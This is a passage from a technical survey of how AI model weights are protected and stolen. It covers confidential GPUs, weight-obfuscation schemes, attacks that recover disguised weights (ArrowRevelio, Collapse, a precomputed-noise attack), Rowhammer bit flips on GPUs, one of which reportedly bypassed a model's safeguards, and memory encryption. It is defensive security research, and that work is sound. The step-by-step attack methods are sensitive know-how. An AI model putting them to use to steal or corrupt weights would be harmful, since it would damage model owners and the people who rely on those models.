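Confidential GPUs are commercial products. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found H100s with confidential computing in full service on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. NVIDIA now also supports it on the B200, B300 and RTX PRO 6000, with up to eight B200s or B300s working together. NVIDIA lists the Vera Rubin NVL72 as in full production. Existing models run without changes, but some programming features and performance measurement tools do not work in confidential mode.

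The user no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators or hypervisor with the weights, but must still trust the CPU's maker, NVIDIA and all the software in the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can also defeat the GPU's protection. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines. Much of NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot fully inspect it.

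Customers who share a group of B300s also depend on the cloud company's software, which controls how NVLink traffic travels between the GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that customers cannot yet verify that software through attestation (the hardware's signed report on what it is running).

A confidential virtual machine protects its contents from the host, but not from its own administrator. This suits a developer who rents a cloud server and controls the virtual machine. A developer who sends a model to a bank's data centre must supply a sealed virtual machine that the bank's staff cannot log in to, and must release the decryption key only after attestation.

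Older GPUs such as the A100 have no confidential mode. Their owners can run a small model entirely in the CPU's TEE, or keep only part of the work there and send the rest to the unprotected GPU.

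## Computing on disguised weights with an untrusted GPU

When a TEE sends part of its work to an unprotected GPU, whoever controls the machine can read everything the GPU receives. Weight obfuscation aims to make this harmless. The TEE disguises the weights with secret values, the GPU computes with the disguised weights, and the TEE uses the secrets to correct the result. The method requires no special accelerator, so it suits phones, laptops and older servers. But the correction must take much less computation than the original calculation, and most disguises that meet this condition have turned out to hide too little.

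### The release, multiply and correct cycle

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying inputs by weight matrices. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, describe how recent systems divide the work. The TEE keeps the lighter steps, such as the non-linear functions, and the GPU does the multiplications. For an input X and a weight matrix W, the cycle is:

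1. The TEE disguises W and releases the result, W̃.
2. The TEE sends X to the GPU, which returns XW̃.
3. The TEE applies a correction that turns XW̃ into XW, and continues with the next light step.

The machine's owner sees X, W̃ and XW̃, but never W or XW.

The safest disguise is to add a random number to every weight. If R is a matrix of such numbers, the TEE releases W̃ = W + R and corrects the answer with

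XW̃ − XR = XW

Without R, the machine's owner learns very little from W̃. But the TEE has to calculate XR, which takes as much work as calculating XW. For one token and a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each takes about 16.8 million multiplications, so using the GPU saves the TEE no work.

### Four cheap disguises

Designers therefore use secrets with a simple structure, so that the TEE needs little computation to correct the results. Zhou and colleagues find four such disguises in the published systems. The last column of the table shows how much work the TEE does to correct m rows of results from an n × n matrix.

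| Disguise | Released weights | Correction | Work for the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | WΠ | XW̃Π⁻¹ | moves numbers, no arithmetic |
| Scaling | WD | XW̃D⁻¹ | mn divisions |
| Sparse mask | W + S | XW̃ − XS | m multiplications for each non-zero entry of S |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | XW̃ − (XA)Bᵀ | about 2mnr multiplications |

The permutation matrix Π changes the order of the columns, and D multiplies each column by its own secret number. The sparse mask S is zero almost everywhere, so it changes only a few weights. A low-rank mask can change all of them, but the TEE builds it from two matrices, A and B, with only r columns each, where r is the mask's rank. With a rank of 1, the correction in the example above takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

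A small example combines permutation and scaling. Suppose the private matrix has the columns (1.1, 2) and (3, 1), and the input is (1, 2). The correct product is (5.1, 5). The TEE multiplies the first column by 5 and the second by 2, then swaps them, so the GPU receives the columns (6, 2) and (5.5, 10). The GPU returns (10, 25.5). The TEE swaps these numbers back, divides 25.5 by 5 and 10 by 2, and gets (5.1, 5).

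The next table shows which disguises the main designs use, according to Zhou and colleagues' classification. Some designs keep the same secrets permanently, while others replace them regularly.

| Design | Year | Disguise | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soter | 2022 | scaling | replaced |
| NNSplitter | 2023 | sparse mask, on about 0.002% of weights | permanent |
| TransLinkGuard | 2024 | permutation | permanent |
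| TSQP | 2025 | scaling, for models with few bits per weight | permanent |
| LoRO | 2025 | low-rank mask | replaced |
| ArrowCloak | 2025 | low-rank mask, scaling and permutation | replaced |

Multiplication counts can make these designs look faster than they are. Zhou and colleagues timed a prototype on one block of BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights. With ArrowCloak, the block took 923 milliseconds, including 6 for the GPU's calculations, 461 for corrections in the TEE and 390 for transfers between the two chips. The prototype ran Python code inside the TEE, so a more careful version should be much faster. The researchers compared the disguises only with one another, so their results do not show how much time the GPU saves.

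### Matching columns by direction

These designs mostly protect models made by fine-tuning a public model on private data. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the public model is an approximate copy of the secret one. An attacker can often identify the public model with the same fingerprinting methods that owners use to recognise stolen copies.

ArrowMatch is an attack that uses the ancestor to undo permutation and scaling. Its designers presented it in *Game of Arrows* at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, explain the idea by treating each column of weights as an arrow. Scaling changes the arrow's length and permutation changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. The attacker can therefore compare directions using the cosine of the angle between two columns a and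 b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the columns point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In the example above, suppose the private column (1.1, 2) came from the public column (1, 2). The GPU receives it as (5.5, 10), which has a cosine of 0.999 with the public column. The other exposed column, (6, 2), has a cosine of 0.71. The attacker therefore matches (5.5, 10) to (1, 2), and repeating this for every column reveals the secret order. The attacker then estimates the columns' lengths by training on a few examples labeled by querying the protected model. *Game of Arrows* reported that five widely used designs leak directions in this way.

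### ArrowCloak's shared mask

The same paper proposed ArrowCloak as a remedy. It turns each arrow away from its original direction by adding a mask before the permutation. If w_i is a private column, the GPU receives

p_i w_i + q_i v

where p_i and q_i are secret numbers for that column. The mask direction v is the same for every column in the matrix. The TEE creates it by multiplying the private columns by random whole numbers and adding them up.

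Adding the mask (10, −5) to the exposed column (5.5, 10) gives (15.5, 5). This lowers the column's cosine with the public column from 0.999 to 0.70, about the same as the wrong column's cosine before masking. ArrowMatch then has little similarity to use for matching, and its copies of ArrowCloak models were hardly better than the black-box baseline, the quality an attacker can reach without the protected weights.

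Because the masks share one direction, the TEE can correct the GPU's answer with little computation. It calculates Xv once, then subtracts the right multiple of it from each column of that answer. Liu and colleagues estimate that in BERT-Base this takes 0.2% of the arithmetic needed to do all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

### The failed appeal to Learning with Errors

ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which many modern encryption schemes rely. In LWE, the attacker receives a matrix A and a list of numbers

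b = As + e (mod q)

and has to find the secret s. The errors e are small random numbers, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would give the answer. With them, nobody knows an efficient method for suitable choices of the numbers.

The designers rewrote ArrowCloak in a similar form. Let H stand for all of its secret steps combined, and let E be the difference between the public and private weights. Then

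W_public = W̃H⁻¹ + E

ArrowCloak can be written in LWE's notation, with H⁻¹ as the secret and E as the errors. Liu and colleagues point out that this does not prove ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, because an easy problem can have the same form. To prove that, the designers would have to reduce LWE to ArrowCloak, which means showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE.

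The arithmetic is wrong too. LWE uses whole numbers, so the designers multiplied the weights by a large factor and rounded them, but they did not adjust for the factor appearing twice in a product. With a factor of 100, for example, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 becomes 50 × 60 = 3,000, when it should be 30. LWE also needs A to be uniformly random and the errors to be independent of it, but W̃ and E both depend on the private weights. Chiang, Zingg and colleagues separately questioned the argument in their July 2026 paper on a system called MOSAIC.

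A failed proof does not by itself give anyone a way to recover the weights. For that, Liu and colleagues turned to the mask.

### ArrowRevelio: removing the mask

ArrowRevelio, their attack from August 2026, relies on the fact that every column's mask points in the same direction. It needs only the public ancestor and one copy of the disguised weights, and works on each matrix as follows:

1. It subtracts the average column from every exposed column, then finds the direction in which the results vary most. This is very close to the mask direction, because each column contains a different multiple of it. The standard tool for this step is singular value decomposition.
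2. It removes everything that points in this direction from both the exposed and the public columns.
3. It compares the remaining parts by cosine and finds the best one-to-one matching for the whole matrix.
4. For each matched pair, it estimates the scale and the amount of mask, subtracts the mask from the exposed column, and divides by the scale.

The last step keeps the fine-tuning changes because the attacker reconstructs each column from the exposed weights and uses the public weights only as a guide.

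An example with three numbers per column shows why removing the mask helps the attacker. Suppose the public columns are (1, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 6), and the mask affects only the third number. A private column (1.1, 2, 1), multiplied by 5 and masked, might become (5.5, 10, 45). Its cosine similarity is then 0.94 with the wrong public column, (3, 1, 6), and 0.62 with the right one, (1, 2, 1). If the attacker ignores the third number, the cosines become 0.73 for the wrong column and 0.999 for the right one. A real column in BERT-Base has at least 768 numbers, so removing one direction loses the attacker very little information.

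Liu and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers, language models, an image segmentation model and two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. The attack correctly matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. The table gives the four cases with a standard measure of quality. Agreement is how often the recovered model gives the same output as the original.

| Model and task | Columns matched | Original score | Recovered score | Agreement |
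|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photographs | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, sentiment | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, sentiment | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, medical image segmentation | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The image generators' columns were also matched almost perfectly, but the recovered models reproduced pictures less exactly. In the examples shown, the pictures had the same main subject as the originals but different details. Small errors in the weights may build up over the many steps an image generator takes to make a picture.

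The attack on BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds. Encryption of this kind should hold out for years, but ArrowCloak has a built-in conflict. The estimated mask direction differs from the true one by an angle θ, which satisfies

sin² θ ≤ 2δ / λ

where λ measures the strength of the mask and δ the strength of everything else in the exposed matrix. A strong mask hides the columns' directions well but is easy to find. A weak mask is harder to find but leaves the directions closer to the originals. In the three models where Liu and colleagues measured θ, it never exceeded 0.032 degrees.

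They also tested whether E looked like random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, which ArrowCloak's designers had considered important. All 73 protected layers in BERT-Base passed, yet the attack still recovered every column's position.

### Masks of higher rank

One repair is to use more mask directions, and Liu and colleagues tested up to 512 of them on BERT-Base. The first row below shows the original ArrowCloak, and the last column compares the TEE's correction with doing all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

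| Mask directions | Columns matched | Agreement with original | Work for the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker could still see the secret order throughout. The recovered model became worse because the attacker could no longer separate the mask from the part of each private column that lay in the same directions. Since the task has only two possible answers, 48% agreement is no better than guessing. At that point, however, the correction takes as much arithmetic as the computation the TEE was meant to avoid, which is also the problem with the fully random mask.

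These figures come from an attack that uses one disguised copy and no training. An attacker who collects several copies, or trains the recovered model on some examples, might do better.

### Collapse: one attack on the whole family

Zhou and colleagues did both in Collapse, an attack from September 2026 on all four disguises. They first proved that any cheap combination of the four, however long, reduces to a single formula:

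W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

Here L is a low-rank mask. The proof merges steps. Two permutations in a row are equivalent to one permutation, and two scalings to one scaling. A low-rank mask stays low-rank after scaling or reordering, and a sparse mask stays sparse. An attack that defeats this formula should therefore work against every design in the family, including those that combine the disguises in new ways.

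All of these combinations leave the directions of the private columns largely exposed. Permutation and scaling never mix columns, a sparse mask leaves nearly all entries unchanged, and a low-rank mask affects only a few directions. Collapse recovers the columns in three stages.

In the first stage, the attacker compares disguised copies of the same matrix from before and after the TEE changed its secrets, and finds corresponding columns by counting independent directions. Suppose each copy has a mask of rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, the 64 exposed columns contain 36 independent directions. The private columns contribute 32 and each mask contributes 2. If the sets share only 31 private columns, the count is 37. The attacker swaps columns in and out until the count reaches 36, then uses similar tests to pair individual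 columns.

In the second stage, the attacker uses four aligned copies to identify the masks' directions and subtract the low-rank mask. In the third, the attacker matches the result to the public ancestor by cosine similarity. Entries that differ unusually from the ancestor probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Finally, the attacker adjusts the column lengths and trains the model on at most 1% of the original amount of task data.

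The table shows the attacker's average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task. "Direct training" means the attacker trained the disguised weights without first removing the disguise.

| Disguise tested | Direct training | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
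| All four disguises together | 39.7% | 90.0% |

An attacker with the unprotected weights and the same training data reached 91.1%, while one with only the public ancestor and that data averaged 62.5%. Collapse therefore gave an attacker nearly everything the disguises were supposed to withhold. Because direct training scored low, these designs could seem secure to anyone who tested only simple attacks.

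Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, but the results are so similar that chance is unlikely to explain them. The tests were also limited to models of up to 1.54 billion weights, to classification tasks, and to each design's weight disguise without the rest of its system.

Collapse also makes it risky to replace keys often, even though doing so normally limits what an attacker can learn. Each replacement gives the attacker another view of the same weights. Keeping the same keys permanently would not protect ArrowCloak, though, because ArrowRevelio needs only one disguised copy.

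### Mixing rows and columns

Zhou and colleagues propose an extension that does mix columns. Each exposed column becomes a combination of two private ones, such as twice column 1 plus three times column 7, so it no longer points in the direction of either. The TEE does the same to the rows, which requires it to disguise the input as well. The GPU receives

X̃ = XM₁ and W̃ = M₁⁻¹(W + L + S)M₂

M₁, M₂ and their inverses are secret matrices with only a few non-zero entries in each row. When the GPU multiplies X̃ by W̃, M₁ cancels out. The TEE then removes M₂ and subtracts the effect of the masks. In the prototype, a BERT-Base block took 903 milliseconds, about the same as with ArrowCloak.

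Against this disguise, Collapse produced copies that were on average exactly as accurate as the black-box baseline, but results varied widely across the nine tests. Accuracy was 22% below the baseline in two tests and 31% above it in another, where a small Qwen model classified sentiment. A sensible thief would use the black-box copy whenever it was more accurate. If those cases are counted as equal to the baseline, the disguised weights still gave the thief an average advantage of about 6%.

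Zhou and colleagues say they do not claim general security for the extension. They tested it against the unmodified Collapse attack and left attacks designed for M₁ and M₂ to future work. The evidence for ArrowCloak's security in 2025 was similar, since it had resisted an attack designed for earlier systems.

Other designs mix the weights more thoroughly. GroupCover, from 2024, mixes whole groups of columns, but it chooses the groups by how similar the columns are. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could guess the groups from the public model that the protected model was derived from.

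### Noise prepared in advance

A model with no public ancestor may also be vulnerable. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack, made without using a public ancestor, on a system modelled on TransLinkGuard.

In this system, the weights of the FFN's down-projection are in a secret order, and the TEE has to put the incoming numbers, a, into the same order. But the GPU calculated those numbers, so the machine's owner could compare them before and after the reordering and read off the key. To prevent this, the TEE adds random noise m before reordering and removes its effect after the GPU has multiplied:

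(a + m)Π · Π⁻¹W − mW = aW

The difficulty is again the cost of the correction. Calculating mW for fresh noise takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer of Llama-3-8B, or over two seconds per token. The designers' shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors n₁ to n_K, along with their products with W, when the system starts. For each token, the TEE combines them with new random multipliers α₁ to α_K:

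m = Σ α_i n_i and mW = Σ α_i (n_i W)

With ten noise vectors, this takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer. But although the noise is different every time, it always lies in the same ten directions. The attack exploits this in three steps:

1. The attacker gives the TEE a list of zeros slightly more than ten times. Each time, the TEE returns nothing but reordered noise.
2. From these samples, the attacker works out the ten directions and builds a filter that removes them.
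3. The attacker sends a list with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, filters out the noise, and sees where the 1 has moved. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole order.

For Llama-3-8B, the attack recovered the secrets of one layer in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. This attacker has to feed chosen numbers into the TEE, whereas Collapse needs only ordinary queries to the model to label its training data, and ArrowRevelio needs no queries.

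Adding more noise vectors would not help much, because a TEE with 128 MB of memory has room for at most 56 per layer, and the attacker would only need more samples. Fresh noise would stop the attack, but Saini and colleagues found that it made the system 37 to 55 times slower. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds instead of 3.61.

The same shortcut weakens protection against corruption. Soter and TSQP check whether the GPU is computing correctly by mixing test inputs, whose correct outputs the TEE already has, with the real ones. The TEE makes these tests by combining inputs from a small stored set, which contains ten in Soter. An attacker who records two separate batches of traffic can look for directions that occur in both, which belong to the tests. The attacker can then return correct results for the tests while falsifying the rest.

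*SLIP* (2024) instead splits the weights mathematically, so that secure hardware keeps the most sensitive part and does little of the computation. It claims provable security with no loss of accuracy. Saini and colleagues list it among the systems that calculate the effect of their noise in advance, but they did not attack it. Preparing noise in advance is safe in principle if the system uses each piece only once. It then needs new noise for every token, which a trusted component has to calculate.

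### MOSAIC and the price of stronger masks

MOSAIC, the July 2026 system whose designers questioned ArrowCloak's proof, also sends multiplications to untrusted GPUs. According to a one-line summary on zkSecurity's news site, it can run models with about 70 billion weights, and its security rests on LWE and a related problem. If its proof is sound, MOSAIC would have the kind of mathematical basis for its security that ArrowCloak only appeared to have.

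The available measurements of MOSAIC come from *Maverick* (2026), which describes a competing system and reports a test of MOSAIC's code on one trusted and three untrusted H200 GPUs. MOSAIC needed all three untrusted GPUs because its masked weights took up about 290 GB. For each generated token, the untrusted GPUs took 479 milliseconds and the trusted GPU took another 43, which limits an answer to about two tokens per second.

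Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster with a single untrusted GPU. However, its times exclude mask preparation, while MOSAIC's include it, and the two systems offer different guarantees. MOSAIC also adds a little noise to the model's outputs. Both systems were tested with a trusted H200, so they are better suited to extending the capacity of a small supply of confidential GPUs than to protecting models on phones.

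### Could a public ancestor reveal LLA's hidden order?

LLA, the lock that keeps a secret order in the accelerator, is open to a similar attack if the model's owner fine-tuned it from a public one. The attacker could apply LLA's other transformations to the public weights, then match the resulting rows with the locked ones to find the order. The following assessment of how well this would work is based on reasoning, not a published test.

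Fine-tuning would probably change the rows too little to stop an attacker from matching them. LLA rotates the protected rows before reordering them, but rotation preserves lengths, so if fine-tuning changed those rows by 5% overall, the rotated rows would also differ by 5%. Correct pairs should then have cosines close to 1, and with groups of 16, the attacker has only 16 candidates for each row.

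LLA's random signs would probably not prevent this, even if they were secret. A negative sign reverses a whole rotated row, so a correct match would have a cosine near −1 instead of 1, which would also reveal the sign. One neuron with much larger weights than the others would be a better obstacle, because it would make all the rotated rows look alike. The attacker could then remove the direction that the rows share, as ArrowRevelio does.

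The attacker needs the model from which the disguised one was derived. When Liu and colleagues tried to attack a disguised GPT-2 using a separately trained model with the same architecture, they matched only 0.09% of the columns.

With a suitable public ancestor of the model, the attacker may not need to find the order. LLA locks only one block's FFN, so however long the key is, the attacker could replace that FFN with the ancestor's and keep everything else. The public FFN should still produce the outliers that later blocks depend on, and the attacker would lose only the changes that fine-tuning made to that FFN.

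## Encrypting and checking weights in the accelerator's memory

Disguising the weights is a workaround for accelerators that cannot protect their own data. A chip designer can protect the weights more directly by keeping them encrypted in memory, so that they are readable only inside the accelerator. The accelerator can also check the data for changes as it arrives.

Without such protection, an administrator can read the weights. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) recovered every byte of the weights of two image classifiers (ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2) and a small language model (DistilBERT-Tiny) from the memory of a Jetson AGX Xavier, an NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices. Naskar used administrator rights but no software flaw. On this board, as on a phone, the CPU and the accelerator share memory chips. These chips are outside the processor, so someone with the right equipment could also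 tap the wires between the chips and the processor.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker without permission to read or write the weights may still be able to change them through Rowhammer. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which drains faster when a program repeatedly accesses an adjacent row of cells. The bit flips if too much charge drains before the chip next refreshes it. The attacker accesses only their own data, so ordinary memory permissions do not prevent the attack.

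*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to do this on a discrete GPU (one with its own memory), the NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. It produced only eight flips, with error correction switched off, but a single flip reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80%.

One bit can do this much damage because the classifiers stored weights in a 16-bit format in which five bits hold the exponent, which sets a number's size. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311.

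Attacks in 2026, including *GeForge* and *GDDRHammer*, went further. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory, the type in the A6000, and found most of them vulnerable. The researchers could not yet compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7 memory.

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes bit flips in the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. An attacker who causes these flips could read and write all of the GPU's memory and take control of the host computer. Corrupting memory can therefore lead to theft, because an attacker with this access can copy another customer's weights.

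These attackers all have to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, so a GPU that serves one customer at a time is much less exposed than one shared by several. Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported Rowhammer attacks outside research.

### What a few flips do to a language model

Language models have billions of weights, but some attacks need to change only a few bits. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that reduced the score of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to 0% with three bit flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy in several language models after a single bit flip.

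Other bit flips leave the model working but change what it does. In *BitHydra* (2025), one to four flips made models generate text up to the maximum length on over 90% of prompts, which raises the owner's computing bill. *TFL* (2026) cites an attack that bypassed a model's safeguards with fewer than 25 flips, and another that made a model give wrong answers in fluent language. An owner might take longer to notice these changes than to notice a ruined model.

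Random bit flips in a model's weights are usually harmless. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, in which about three in every 10,000 weight bits flipped at random. The model stayed close to normal in most trials but failed badly in 26. In representative failures, the researchers found single bits that could cause the collapse alone.

A targeted attack is harder in practice than these counts suggest. The attacker needs to know which bits matter, which normally requires having the weights, and then needs a memory cell that happens to flip in the right place. Keeping the weights secret makes the important bits harder to find, but it helps less when the model was built from a public one. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that flips chosen on a language model also worked on models that add image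 input to it. Without a new search for vulnerable bits, accuracy fell by at least half in the tested cases.

The second problem has become smaller. Lin and colleagues had eight bit flips to choose from. GPUThor, a 2026 attack from the University of Toronto, produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards without error correction. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l'attacco che aggira l'ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* reports these figures and adds that finding a usable flip took about 1.1 minutes instead of 21.9 hours.

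### What error-correcting memory catches and misses

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with the data. The usual version, SECDED, corrects one flipped bit in each protected piece of memory and detects two. It does this by storing only patterns that differ from one another in at least four bits.

The simplest such code stores every bit four times, as 0000 or 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips to give 0001, the memory restores the nearest valid pattern, 0000. After two flips, 0011 is equally close to both patterns, so the memory reports an error it cannot repair. After three flips, 0111 is closest to 1111, so the memory changes it to the wrong value. Four flips give 1111, which is a valid pattern, so the memory detects no error. Real codes need far fewer extra bits but have the same limits.

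After the 2025 attack, NVIDIA advised owners to switch on ECC. Sims estimates that ECC reduces performance by roughly 10%, and Lin and colleagues note that some cloud companies let customers switch it off. ECC can correct an isolated bit flip like those in the 2025 attack. However, GPUThor produced 387 double errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and two triple errors that ECC corrected wrongly.

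Only two errors were silent, but an attacker can also use detected errors. According to TecnoAndroid, they made an A6000 reset every two hours, interrupting everyone's work, and the card eventually reported that it needed replacing. The attackers also gained full control of the host with ECC on. *GPUThor* (2026) concludes that NVIDIA's advice is insufficient, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the company issued a security notice on 21 August. The GPUThor researchers expect the attack to work on the A100 too, and say that newer memory types with ECC may be vulnerable if an attacker can cause several flips at once.

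ECC also has no secret key, so someone who can write to memory, rather than only disturb it, can store false weights with matching ECC bits.

### Encrypting with counters

Most secure accelerator designs encrypt memory with AES in counter mode. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, write it as

C = P ⊕ AES_K(PA ‖ VN)

P is the data and C is the encrypted version. PA is the data's address in memory, VN is a version number that goes up each time the chip writes to that address, and ‖ joins the two. AES uses the secret key K to turn the joined value into a random-looking string called a pad. The same pad decrypts the data, because applying ⊕ twice with the same pad restores the original.

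This mode is fast because the pad does not depend on the data. The chip can calculate the pad while waiting for memory to respond, and then needs to do only the ⊕ step when the data arrives.

No two pieces of data may share a pad. If they did, an attacker could combine the two encrypted pieces, and the pad would cancel out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If P₁ were all zeros, the result would be P₂ itself. Neural networks can contain many zeros, so this is a realistic danger. Including the address gives each location its own pad, and including the version number gives new data a new pad when it replaces old data.

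Counter mode does not protect weights against corruption. Suppose a weight is 1011 and the pad is 0110, so memory holds 1101. If Rowhammer flips the first bit, memory holds 0101, which decrypts to 0011. The first bit of the weight has flipped, as it would have without encryption.

### Checking data and rejecting old copies

To detect changes, the chip stores a message authentication code (MAC) with each piece of data. It calculates this short checksum from the data and a secret key when writing, and repeats the calculation when reading. A changed bit almost certainly gives a different MAC, and an attacker without the key has about one chance in 2⁶⁴ of guessing the right 8-byte value. Unlike ECC, a MAC can detect any number of flipped bits, but it cannot repair them, so the chip has to stop and load a clean copy.

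The MAC calculation should include the address, since an attacker could otherwise swap two valid pieces of data. It should also include the version number, to prevent replay. Without it, an attacker who saved a model's old encrypted weights and their MACs could put them back after the developer updates the model to fix a flaw, and every MAC would still be correct.

The chip then needs a safe place for the version numbers. A 16 GB memory holds about 268 million 64-byte pieces, so a list with a 7-byte number for each takes up 1.9 GB. General-purpose designs such as Intel's original SGX therefore keep the list in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replay old numbers along with old data. To prevent this, they add an integrity tree, a hierarchy of checks in which each level covers the one below and only the top stays on the chip. Reading one piece of data can require several more reads to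 check its version number.

### How much data each MAC should cover

An 8-byte MAC for every 64 bytes of data adds 8/64, or 12.5%, to the storage. Dividing the data into larger pieces requires fewer MACs, but the chip has to read a whole piece before it can check any of it. The table applies this calculation to Llama-3-8B with one byte per weight.

| One 8-byte MAC for every | Storage for MACs | Data read before the check is complete |
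|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 1 GB | 64 bytes |
| 512 bytes | 125 MB | 512 bytes |
| 8 KiB | 7.8 MB | 8 KiB |
| transformer block | 256 bytes | over 200 MB |
| model | 8 bytes | 8 GB |

The MACs for whole transformer blocks are small enough to keep on the chip, where an attacker cannot access them. But a chip with a few megabytes of internal memory cannot hold 200 MB of weights while it checks them, so it has to start computing with weights that may have been altered and withhold the output until the check succeeds.

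Large pieces are also inefficient when the accelerator needs only part of one. If a tile in a layer's multiplication ends halfway through a piece, the accelerator has to fetch the rest just to check the MAC.

### MGX and SeDA

An ordinary program may write to any address at any time, so its processor has to track every version number. A neural network's writes are far more predictable. The chip writes the weights once, when the model loads, so one version number can cover all of them. It writes each layer's output in a fixed order, so it can compute those version numbers from a small counter. MGX, a 2022 design, uses this predictability to avoid storing a list of version numbers or an integrity tree, but it still stores a MAC for each piece of data.

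SeDA also stores fewer MACs. The chip combines the MACs of all the pieces in a layer with ⊕ and keeps only the result. SeDA includes each piece's address, layer and position in its MAC. Otherwise, an attacker could rearrange a layer's pieces without changing the combined MAC, because ⊕ gives the same result in any order.

Xuan and colleagues compared these designs in a simulation of 13 neural networks on two chips. One chip resembled Google's first TPU, and the other resembled the neural processor in a Samsung phone. In the first two rows, each MAC covers 64 bytes.

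| Protection | Extra memory traffic, server / phone | Slowdown, server / phone |
|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, with integrity tree | 30% / 28.29% | 22.04% / 21.10% |
| MGX | 12.51% / 12.63% | 10.93% / 10.95% |
| SeDA | 0.12% / 0.03% | under 1% on both |

With a MAC for every 512 bytes, MGX's slowdown fell to 4.28% on the server chip and 2.90% on the phone chip. Using larger pieces can therefore provide most of SeDA's advantage over MGX, with a much shorter wait before each check than checking a whole layer at once would require.

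The SGX row is for a general-purpose scheme added to a simulated accelerator, so it isn't comparable with the loss of about 5 to 6% that Chrapek and colleagues measured for SGX on real Intel processors. The MGX figures also come from SeDA's designers, who had an interest in outperforming MGX.

*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extends SeDA with an intermediate MAC for each tile and a new way to choose the size of the pieces. The researchers estimate that the SGX-style scheme increases energy use by up to 30.8% and their own by less than 1.6%. Their traffic figures for the same 13 networks are identical to those from 2025, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

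The 13 networks include LeNet, AlexNet and one transformer, but no large language model. MGX could slow language models more than it slows these networks, because a chip serving one user reads nearly all the weights for each token and spends most of its time waiting for memory. An extra 12.5% of traffic would make each token take up to 12.5% longer. Layer MACs suit language models well because the chip reads their weights in order.

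### A problem with SeDA's encryption

An AES circuit produces a pad for only 16 bytes at a time, so 64 bytes need four circuits or four runs of one circuit. SeDA saves chip area by running AES once and making several pads from the result. It combines the result, s, with different round keys, the intermediate keys that AES derives from K. The first two pads might be s ⊕ k₁ and s ⊕ k₂.

In 2026, Xuan and colleagues argued that this is safe because each pad looks random. That may be true of a single pad, but an attacker can compare two of them:

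C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ k₁ ⊕ k₂

The AES result s cancels out, so an attacker who knows 32 bytes of the weights, such as a run of zeros, can calculate k₁ ⊕ k₂. AES derives each round key from the previous one by a public and reversible rule. If k₁ and k₂ are consecutive round keys of 128-bit AES, the attacker can recover the key K from k₁ ⊕ k₂ with a few lines of algebra and decrypt the whole model.

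This objection follows from the published formulas and is not a tested attack. The 2026 design uses random combinations of round keys instead of taking them in sequence, but s still cancels, and each comparison reveals something about the keys. The safe solution is to run AES separately for every 16 bytes, which loses the saving in chip area. SeDA's MACs use a different key, so the traffic figures in the table should still hold.

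### Tessera: decryption on the way to the accelerator

Naskar's design, Tessera, is for devices like the Jetson, where the CPU and accelerator share memory. It places a decryption circuit between the memory and the accelerator:

1. The accelerator requests 64 bytes of weights.
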